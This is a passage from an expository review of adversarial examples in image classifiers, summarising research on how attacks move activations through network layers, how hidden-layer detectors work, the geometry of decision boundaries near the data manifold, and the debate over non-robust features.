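At δ = 10, the attack removes about a third of the distance to the guide at the early layer and 88% at the last hidden layer. Sabour and colleagues didn't find a simple relation between a layer's size and how close they could get to the guide, though the last hidden layer's smaller size should leave the attacker much more freedom. The attacker can alter about 155,000 pixel values in both cases, but has to match about 187,000 units at the early layer and only 4,096 at the last hidden layer.

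The attack also worked on networks with random weights. When those weights were orthonormal (perpendicular directions of equal length), the last hidden layer was about as easy to manipulate as in the trained network. An untrained network hasn't learned class clusters, so the ability to move a picture's activations this far doesn't depend on them. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be responsible. In a trained network, this movement is dangerous because the readout assigns labels according to where the activations land.

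The linear account doesn't readily explain these results. Sabour and colleagues used the network's best linear approximation around the source picture to choose a perturbation, then tested it on the real network. The altered picture kept at least 80% of its original distance from the guide. Stepwise optimisation on the real network could reduce the distance to half or less at all the layers they compared, including the second convolutional layer, if δ was large enough. A linear approximation at the source can be accurate enough to push a picture across a boundary but not to steer it to a chosen point.

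The method didn't always work on handwritten digits and other low-resolution pictures, and for some of them it needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at the last hidden layer of a CaffeNet further trained on photographic styles.

Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can also have nearly identical activation vectors. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that such pairs are easy to construct at the last hidden layer. This is a problem for systems that search by activation distance. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (Niccoli et al., 2026) proposes protecting people's privacy by attacking programs that retrieve similar photographs from a gallery to guess where a photograph was taken. Before the attack, the five nearest matches often show the same landmark or place.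 After a perturbation with the small budget ε = 2, they come from visually unrelated places.

### Following adversarial pictures through the layers

Most attacks are designed to change the label without specifying where the activation vector should end up. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) tracks adversarial examples through two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. It uses four attacks, each designed around a different norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The table shows the average perturbations on CIFAR-10, where pictures have 1,024 pixels and colour values range from 0 to 1.

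| Norm the attack is designed for | Pixels changed | ℓ2 length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 10 | 2.19 | 0.81 |
| ℓ1 | 66 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 (Carlini and Wagner) | 429 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| ℓ∞ (PGD) | 1,023 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

At each layer, they found the training pictures nearest to each adversarial picture, counting only those from its correct class and the class the network predicted. They then calculated the share from the correct class. If an attack moved pictures into the wrong cluster, this share would fall from near 1 to near 0.

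Only PGD clearly moved pictures into another class's cluster. In the CIFAR-10 network and the fully connected MNIST network, nearly all the neighbours belonged to the wrong class after several layers. In the convolutional MNIST network, they switched to the wrong class only at the end. With the ℓ0 attack, a small majority of the neighbours eventually belonged to the wrong class. With the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the adversarial pictures often had more neighbours from the correct class even near the last hidden layer, though the network misclassified them.

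That last result would be impossible in a fully collapsed network, because all the training pictures of a class lie at its mean and the readout assigns the class with the nearest mean. In a less collapsed network, a picture just past the boundary can still have most of its neighbours on the other side. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, so they tend to stop just past the boundary, whereas PGD uses almost the whole budget and continues to raise the loss after the label has changed. Length can't fully explain the difference, since the ℓ0 perturbations on CIFAR-10 were even longer than PGD's, but the ℓ0 attack stops as soon as the label changes.

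Counting neighbours doesn't show how far away a class is, and distances aren't comparable between layers with different numbers of units. So Pócoš and colleagues approximated each adversarial activation vector by a weighted average of nearby training vectors. They then averaged the corresponding training pictures with the same weights and measured how far the blended picture was from each class in pixel space. In almost all cases, the distance to the predicted class fell from layer to layer. It fell gradually in the fully connected network, but mostly in the last few hidden layers of the other two.

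They also found that the activation vectors of adversarial pictures were mixed in with those of ordinary test pictures, though less so towards the end of the network. So an adversarial picture doesn't have to leave the region of activation space that ordinary pictures occupy. By contrast, noise patterns that the networks classified with at least 95% confidence stayed apart from the test pictures at every layer.

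*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found a clearer move, using attacks on ImageNet pictures that aim for a particular wrong class. At the last convolutional layer, many of the adversarial pictures were further from their original class than pictures in that class typically are from each other, and most were close to the target class.

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, studied which connections a picture uses rather than where its activation vector lies. For each picture, they treated the network as a graph of units and gave every connection a strength equal to the absolute value of its weight times the activation passing through it. They then added the connections one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and recorded when separate pieces of the graph appeared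 and merged. This method, called persistent homology, finds which parts of a shape last over many scales. The pieces that lasted longest represented the main structure that the picture activated.

In Gebhart and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial attacks seemed to alter the structure that the source picture already activated, and the effects of these alterations grew in later layers. Adversarial pictures usually activated more connections than the originals, but the added connections didn't belong to the target class or any other particular class. If the attacks worked by imitating the target class, those connections should also have appeared in the structures that ordinary pictures of that class activate.

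Gebhart and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on these structures, using only ordinary pictures. It recovered the true class of 70% to 83% of adversarial pictures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all of which the networks had misclassified. The structures include connections from the early layers, where an adversarial picture still closely resembles its source, which makes the result less surprising. The networks were also small, and the PGD budget was only 0.001, so the attack had little room to go beyond the boundary.

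Sabour and colleagues' comparison of attacks fits with this. They measured what percentage of the units active for either an altered picture or its source were active for both.

| CaffeNet layer | Attack on the label | Attack that copies a guide |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional | 70% | 33% |
| Last hidden | 39% | 12% |

After both attacks, the altered image resembles its source less at each successive layer, but the label attack preserves much more of the source's pattern. The images it produces also fit poorly among their nearest neighbours in the predicted class, while those from the guide attack look like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood.

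An attack can therefore move a picture completely into another class's cluster, but it doesn't need to do so to cause a wrong label. Many attacks leave the picture near the decision boundary, with an activation pattern that still reflects its true class.

### Detecting adversarial pictures from hidden layers

If an adversarial picture resembles one class in the early layers and another at the end, the disagreement might reveal the attack. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses this idea. At every layer, it finds the training pictures whose activation vectors are nearest to the new picture's and checks whether their labels match the network's answer.

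Suppose a network labels a picture "dog", and of the picture's ten nearest neighbours at each of four layers, 10, 9, 6 and 1 are not dogs. Then 26 of the 40 neighbours disagree with the label. The method compares this count with the counts for held-out ordinary pictures. If only 1% of those have 26 or more disagreeing neighbours, the label "dog" gets a credibility of 0.01. Pócoš and colleagues based their neighbour counts on this method, and their results show a weakness in it. When an attacked picture's neighbours still come from the correct class, they disagree with the wrong label, and the method should detect the attack. But after PGD, the neighbours in the late layers match the wrong label, so only the early layers can reveal the attack.

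*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), by Ma and colleagues, uses the distances to the neighbours instead of their labels. If a point's k nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ to rₖ, in increasing order, an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension is

−1 / average of log(rᵢ / rₖ)

For three neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the estimate is about 1.4. For distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is about 19. Nearly equal distances suggest that the points around the picture spread out in many directions. Ma and colleagues expected this pattern around adversarial pictures because they thought an attack pushes a picture off the surface where ordinary data lie. They calculated the estimate at each layer and trained a simple classifier on the results to tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones.

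Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that this measure detects adversarial examples in fewer settings than the first results suggested, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it had limitations when they varied the attack's confidence, which is how strongly the network must favour the wrong class before the attack stops. It was ineffective when they made the adversarial pictures on a different network from the one under attack.

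Hidden layers can be useful for detecting adversarial examples, even though the layers' scale is arbitrary. Armenta compared the last hidden layer of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a description of each picture that doesn't change when we rescale units. The last hidden layer gave better results with five of six types of detector and against all 16 attacks. But detectors that rely on hidden layers have generally failed when the attacker knew about the detector.

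## Where do adversarial inputs lie relative to natural images?

An adversarial picture lies in a part of input space that the network assigns to the wrong class. It is surprising that a tiny change to a natural picture can reach such a region, because natural pictures of different classes are much too far apart for a tiny change to turn a real cat into a real dog.

### Natural classes are far apart

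In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance in each of four data sets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Data set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget ε |
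|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures hold after removing a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. An attacked CIFAR-10 test image stays within 0.031 of the original and at least 0.189 from every training image of another class.

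Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier gives each input the label of the class that contains the nearest point. Changing an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label can't change. If the CIFAR-10 classes as a whole were as far apart as their training images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on adversarial perturbations.

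This classifier needs to know every possible picture of each class. With only the training pictures, it becomes the nearest-picture classifier, and the version that uses straight-line distance labels only 35.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. It is therefore easy to make a classifier robust around known pictures, but hard to make it accurate on new ones as well. Yang and colleagues built proof-of-concept networks that are both robust and accurate on some of the data sets, and they blame training methods for the usual shortfall. They also concede that pictures from different classes might lie closer together in an unlimited supply, though such pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets.

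The network's decision boundary passes close to a natural image in a region that contains no natural images of the other class. Overlap between natural classes therefore doesn't explain adversarial examples within the usual perturbation budgets.

### Tilted boundaries

One explanation for such a boundary is its orientation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first describe a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a wide margin, on two classes of artificial pictures, with 5,000 pictures of 100 by 100 pixels in each class. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. To change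 its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half grey and then white, which would also change the label a person gives. Linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile.

Their account depends on the angle between the boundary and the data. Suppose two classes have means at x = −1 and x = 1, and pictures hardly vary in a second direction, y. The boundary x = 0 is 1 away from each mean. If it tilts by an angle θ around the origin, it still passes between the classes, because all the pictures have a y close to 0. But its distance from each mean shrinks to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees. At these angles, the shortest path from a mean to the boundary is almost entirely along y, the direction in which natural pictures hardly vary.

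Tilting the boundary can have very little effect on accuracy. If the pictures follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 along x and one millionth along y, Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of 0.2% of them. By the same formula, tilting it to 89 degrees instead changes 1.8%. If the pictures don't vary along y, no tilt short of 90 degrees changes any label.

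Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's boundary and the boundary of a nearest-mean classifier. In a collapsed network, the readout already chooses the class with the nearest mean, so by this measure its boundaries have no tilt in the last hidden layer. Any tilt must be in input space and come from how the earlier layers turn pixels into activations.

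Overfitting can tilt a boundary. A direction with little variation can still help to fit a few unusual training pictures, and nothing else in the data prevents the classifier from using it. Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, controls the tilt of support vector machines. The classifier approached the nearest-mean rule when the penalty was very strong, but overfitted and had strong adversarial examples when it was very weak. Some tilt can be useful because the nearest-mean rule isn't always the most accurate.

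Their mathematics covers only flat boundaries, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the analogy by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. That would explain its observation that adversarial examples lie closer to the manifold of natural images after adversarial training with a stronger attack.

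### Directions that lead off the manifold

CIFAR-10 images are points in a 3,072-dimensional space. If they lie on a manifold of about 20 dimensions, its codimension, the number of independent directions that lead off it, is about 3,050. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that this high codimension is a key reason why adversarial examples are so common. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. This region is a 3,072-dimensional tube, but the training images lie only on the manifold itself, so a classifier can be right at every point on the manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube.

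A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Each step of gradient descent changes its weights by a combination of training pictures. Suppose all the pictures lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace through the origin. The weights in the other 3,052 directions then keep their random starting values, because no training picture has any component there. If the weights end up with the same typical size in every direction, the full weight vector is √(3,072/20), or about 12.4, times as long as the part within the subspace. A picture's distance to the boundary is its score difference divided by the length of the weight vector, so the leftover weights tilt the boundary and bring it 12.4 times closer without changing the label of any natural picture.

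High codimension leaves room for adversarial examples, but it doesn't force a classifier to be fragile. On a flat manifold, moving a picture at a right angle to the surface adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training picture, so a nearest-neighbor classifier's answer doesn't change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that classification algorithms differ in how sensitive they are to codimension. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) makes the same geometric argument and proposes a modified form of adversarial training.

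An experiment by Tanay and Griffin is also evidence against codimension as a sufficient cause. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise, giving 51 times as many dimensions. The perturbations that fooled a support vector machine on 99% of the test digits were about as visible as at the original size. This classifier penalises large weights, which pushes leftover weights like those in the previous example toward zero.

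Shamir and colleagues (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose how training could bring the boundary so close. In the first phase, which they call clinging, the boundary moves towards the manifold until the two run side by side. In the second, dimpling, the boundary bends slightly to put each training picture on the correct side. If the manifold is a sheet of paper with red and blue dots, the boundary is a second sheet lying almost on top of it, passing just above the red dots and just below the blue ones. The shortest way across the boundary from any dot is then straight off the paper. In Tanay and Griffin's account, by contrast, the boundary cuts through the paper between the colours and comes close to the dots only because it cuts at a shallow angle.

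The dimpled manifold model explains why most adversarial perturbations look like noise rather than features of the other class, since they point away from natural images. But it describes only one way to separate the classes. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured also allow a boundary far from all the images, so the model still has to explain why training tends to produce one that stays close to them. It also doesn't cover attacks that stay on the manifold.

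### Boundaries around real pictures

These accounts make different predictions about the decision boundaries near an image. If the only nearby boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation meets it at a right angle, so moving perpendicular to that perturbation never brings the image closer to the boundary. If a network is unconstrained in thousands of directions, the boundary could be close in many perpendicular directions at once.

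Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for such directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, until they had 50. They did this for two residual architectures, using both ordinary and adversarial training for each. The table gives accuracy after a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length along either the first or the tenth direction.

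| Length | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

In the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.5 was enough to change the predicted class in each of the first ten directions. The required length grew slowly up to the fiftieth direction, where the perturbations were still hard to see. A single tilted plane can't produce this pattern, so the boundary must curve around the image, or several boundaries with different classes must surround it. The codimension argument fits better, but 50 directions out of 3,072 are too few to show how many lead to a nearby boundary.

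Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions they had found. The boundary was usually only a little further away, which is more evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. However, the result is biased towards short distances, because they recorded a distance only if the search reached the boundary before any pixel left its allowed range. In the ordinary network this could exclude up to 60% of the mixtures, likely those where the boundary was far away.

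Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the natural images and made it flatter. Changes in architecture or test accuracy had much less effect.

### Errors on the manifold

An adversarial example can lie on the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data whose manifold is known exactly: two concentric spheres in high-dimensional space, with one class on each. They proved an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest misclassified point. For a given error rate, this limit is the same for every model.

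This is because most points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to any given equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a coordinate of a random point typically has a size of about 0.045. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of this sphere. The errors are furthest from the other points if they form one round cap. A cap of this size starts about 0.14 above the equator, and since most points are near height 0, they are about 0.14 from the nearest error. Two random points are typically 1.4 apart. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the average point is only about 0.21 from an error. On an ordinary circle of radius 1, by contrast, a random point is on average about 1.3 from an arc that makes up 0.1% of the circle.

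Gilmer and colleagues trained networks with several architectures on the spheres and found that the networks' error sets came close to this theoretical limit. For this data, then, vulnerability follows from ordinary test error, and a network at the limit can become more robust only by lowering its test error.

The argument is weaker for photographs because their manifold seems to have far fewer dimensions. If photographs were spread evenly over a 20-dimensional sphere and a network misclassified 5% of them, the average photograph could be 0.36 of the radius from the nearest error. A change that large would probably be visible. This estimate is rough because real manifolds aren't spheres, but it suggests that on-manifold errors are too far away to explain most attacks on image classifiers.

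Stutz and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2019. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz's group showed that the usual adversarial examples leave the manifold, and claimed that those on the manifold are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new pictures. One can look for on-manifold examples by training a generative model that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, then searching over the list instead of the pixels. The result is only as reliable as the model's approximation of the manifold, and this line of work used artificial data and fairly simple image collections.

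The distinction between points on and off the manifold of natural images helps explain how an ordinary network can label most unaltered images correctly and still have no robust accuracy. Its accuracy depends on where the decision boundary cuts the manifold, but its robust accuracy also depends on where the boundary lies in the surrounding space. Training on more natural images can correct the boundary on the manifold without correcting it in that space.

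Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates two questions that the terms "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" can blur: which natural images a perturbation of a given size can push across the decision boundary, and what path a particular attack takes to get there. A vulnerable natural image is on the manifold by definition, even if every successful path leaves the manifold. An attack can also fail on a vulnerable image because it follows poor gradient information.

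Huang also argues against judging a network by its robust accuracy at one budget. As the budget grows from δ to δ + t, the share of newly vulnerable pictures in one local region grows roughly like t^γ, with

γ = (m − d) / β

Here m is the dimension of the manifold, d is the number of directions along it in which the required budget stays the same, and β describes how the required budget rises in the other directions (1 for a linear rise, 2 for a quadratic one). In the regular case on a 20-dimensional manifold, d is 19 and β is 1, so doubling t doubles the newly vulnerable share. If d is 17, with β still 1, doubling t multiplies the share by eight. Two networks with equal robust accuracy at one budget can therefore have very different robust accuracy at a slightly larger one. The theory relies on many regularity assumptions and is presented without experiments, so it is useful for organising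 the other accounts but not for choosing between them.

### How much of input space does a class fill?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the regions that a network assigns to each class rather than the manifold of natural images. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible inputs that the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence.

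To sample this set, they start from a random noise image, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keeping pixel values within range, until the confidence passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how many directions the results vary in. Their main measure is the participation ratio, calculated from the variances λ along the principal directions:

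participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance. They also use the two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension. With so many dimensions, a million samples are too few for this method, so they treat its results for the networks as lower bounds.

| Pictures | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
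|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |

In an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, gave similar results. For pictures of CIFAR-10 size, the set that CLIP matched closely to "a photo of a cat" had a ratio of 2,650 out of a possible 3,072. At full resolution, a prompt of random letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom".

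Salvatore and colleagues argue that these sets fill so much of input space that every picture is close to every class. They call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If they are right, more robust networks should have sets that are lower in dimension and further from a typical input.

They tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although the networks had not been trained to lower it. The average squared distance from a noise image to a set was close to zero for the sets with the highest dimension and about 600 for those with the lowest. When they repeated the search for the truck class starting from natural images of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter but closely followed those from noise.

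Nearly all the samples looked like noise to a person. The exceptions came from the classes with the lowest ratios in the most robust networks. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer classes had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and their samples were recognisable. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of the samples were recognisable.

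### Distance in a simple model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class set by a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term counts the directions that the ellipsoid lacks. In each of them, the point and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and their squared difference averages 1/6.

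With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, which corresponds to a distance of 22.6. With d = 3,060, it is 12/6 = 2, which corresponds to a distance of 1.4. A perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel value has a length of about 1.7, so by the first term alone, an ordinary attack would reach a set with 3,060 dimensions but fall far short of one with 20.

The second term weakens this result. It is positive if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point even in the directions it spans. When Salvatore and colleagues chose radii to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's class set, the squared distance for a full-dimensional ellipsoid was about 50. The distance was therefore about 7, four times the distance the budget allows.

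The model fits robust networks even less well. With d = 250, the first term alone gives a distance of 21.7, yet the network with 71.07% robust accuracy still misclassifies 29% of the test images under an attack limited to 1.7. Part of the mismatch comes from the definition, since an attack only has to change the label, not reach 90% confidence in the new one. The formula shows why dimension could matter, but it doesn't predict which attacks succeed.

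### Does the dimension come from the network or from the noise?

A network's confidence changes continuously, so an input with 95% confidence has neighbours in every direction that are still above 90%. The set of inputs above 90% therefore strictly has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The participation ratio measures how evenly a sample of this set is spread across those dimensions, which can depend on how the sample was made.

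In an ordinary network, the sampling barely moves the noise images before they pass 90% confidence. The noise has a variance of 1/12 in each of 3,072 directions, for a total of 256. The longest move within the usual perturbation budget has a squared length of only 3. After such a short move, the samples will normally be spread out almost as evenly as the original noise, whatever the shape of the class set.

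We can compare the reported ratios with those of pure noise. For N samples of noise with D pixel values, the expected participation ratio is about

D / (1 + D/N)

With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000. They also find that samples from ordinary networks have variances mostly around 0.1, near the noise's variance of 1/12, and the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. The result for the meaningless CLIP prompt also fits this explanation.

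The short distances had already shown that the class set comes close to nearly every noise image. The value of 3,060 mostly confirms this, so the two measurements aren't independent evidence for the theory. If the sampling started from photographs and the moves were equally short, the samples would largely inherit the photographs' few dimensions, and the ratio for the same set would be much lower.

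But although a short move keeps the ratio high, a long move doesn't have to lower it. Suppose a network labels everything on one side of a distant flat boundary "cat". If pixel values had no limits, every noise image would move a long way in the same direction, and the samples would still vary in almost all 3,072 directions. Longer moves alone therefore don't explain the drop to about 250 in the most robust networks. Their gradients must steer different noise images towards a limited range of patterns, which a person can recognise in a few classes.

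This drop doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. A training method could lower the dimension and increase robustness independently, and a direct test would have to lower the dimension on purpose and then measure robust accuracy. The sampling procedure also varied somewhat. Salvatore and colleagues had to add noise or momentum to the search for some of the more robust networks, and the search failed for one class in each of two networks. They left out networks with masked gradients.

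Their stronger claim is that a network cannot be robust unless its class sets have as few dimensions as natural classes. The half-noise pictures of Tanay and Griffin are a counterexample. The linear classifier's set for the white class contains every picture whose right half is bright enough, so it extends in all 10,000 directions, and samples that started from noise would vary in nearly all of them. The natural class varies in only 5,000, because its right half is always white. Yet a picture with a black right half is about 35 units from the boundary, so no small perturbation can move it across.

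## Does training build the clusters on fragile features?

Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for boundaries that tilt along directions in which natural images hardly vary. But a faint pattern can still predict the class well. If training builds class clusters on such patterns, the clusters predict the labels of new images well, but a tiny change to the input can reverse the pattern and move an image into the wrong cluster.

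Suppose we describe each image by the strength of a coarse pattern u and a faint pattern v, which vary independently within each class. u averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. v averages 0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow normal distributions, u alone gives the right class 84% of the time and v alone 98%. The most accurate classifier gives v 40 times the weight of u and is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.125 from each class mean, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only u. More training data wouldn't change this, because v does predict the class.

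Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image data sets contain many patterns like v, and that ordinary training uses them because its only goal is accuracy. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, they measure

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

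robust usefulness = average of [ min over δ within the budget of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered inputs but not under attack. In the example, v has a usefulness of 0.89 and u has 0.71. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.125 reduces v's usefulness to −0.22, so v points to the wrong class, but reduces u's only to 0.62.

### Training on robust features alone

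Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to filter them out, treating the activations in its last hidden layer as the robust features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, changed it by gradient descent until its activation vector was close to that of x, and gave it the label of x. They chose the starting image independently of this label, so patterns left over from it shouldn't help predict the label.

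A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy on the original test images, both with and without attacks, though less than the network used as the filter. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain mainly robust features.

A control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. This is similar to the attack in which Sabour and colleagues copied a guide picture's activations. The changed images mostly still looked like their starting images. A new network trained on these images had good accuracy but almost no robustness. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images weren't simply encoding one network's weights.

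### Training on images with wrong labels

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the fragile features. They slightly perturbed each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled the image with that class. An image labelled "cat" might still clearly show a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

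| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible content of an image is almost useless for predicting its label. If the new network could learn only from visible content, it would classify about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

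The fixed rule is a harder test because a network that relies on visible content would score close to zero. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify unaltered images.

This also suggests why adversarial examples carry over between networks. If different networks learn the same fragile features, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50 toward fixed target classes. The better an architecture did on unaltered test images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

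### Replies and counterexamples

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in August 2019, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may add faint but robust cat features to the image. He found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. This weakens the result but leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. Robust features are a less likely explanation with fixed targets, because any faint cat features compete with the full-strength dog features in the same image.

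In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace sees the experiment with perturbed images as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Those errors can be informative, because a frog image that a model classifies as a cat usually contains something the model associates with cats. But when the target class is chosen at random, the label doesn't depend on the unaltered image. The perturbation is then the only link between image and label, so it must contain the information the new network learns.

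A fragile feature may also be useful only because it includes a robust one. In an example that Ilyas and colleagues take from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), a feature is the sum of a robust pattern that predicts the class and a fragile pattern that doesn't. The sum still predicts the class, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the fragile part. If all fragile features were like this, training on relabelled images would fail, because the new network would learn the fragile pattern, which doesn't predict the class of unaltered images. The accuracies in the table show that this can't be the whole explanation.

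Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than properties of the data. They don't fool other networks, and training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this counterexample. They claim only that useful, non-robust features exist, and that networks will remain vulnerable unless training discourages networks from using those features, as adversarial training does.

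### Fragile sums of robust features

Training can also create a fragile feature by adding up many robust ones. Suppose there are k clusters, each centred at a distance of 1 from the origin along its own direction, and the k directions are perpendicular to each other. Half of the clusters belong to class A and half to class B. Any two centres are √2 apart, so a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest centre has a margin of √2/2, or about 0.71, at every centre.

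A linear classifier can use a weight vector w equal to the sum of the class A centres minus the sum of the class B centres. The score w·x is 1 at every centre of class A and −1 at every centre of class B, so this classifier also gets every centre right. But w adds or subtracts k perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its length is √k and the margin at each centre is only 1/√k, or 0.1 with 100 clusters.

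To reach the boundary from a centre of class A, an attacker lowers the input's coordinates along all 50 centres of class A by 0.01 and raises those along the 50 centres of class B by 0.01. The score becomes

0.99 − 49 × 0.01 − 50 × 0.01 = 0

The input has moved by √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. It is still 1.40 from the nearest centre of class B, so by distance it clearly belongs to class A.

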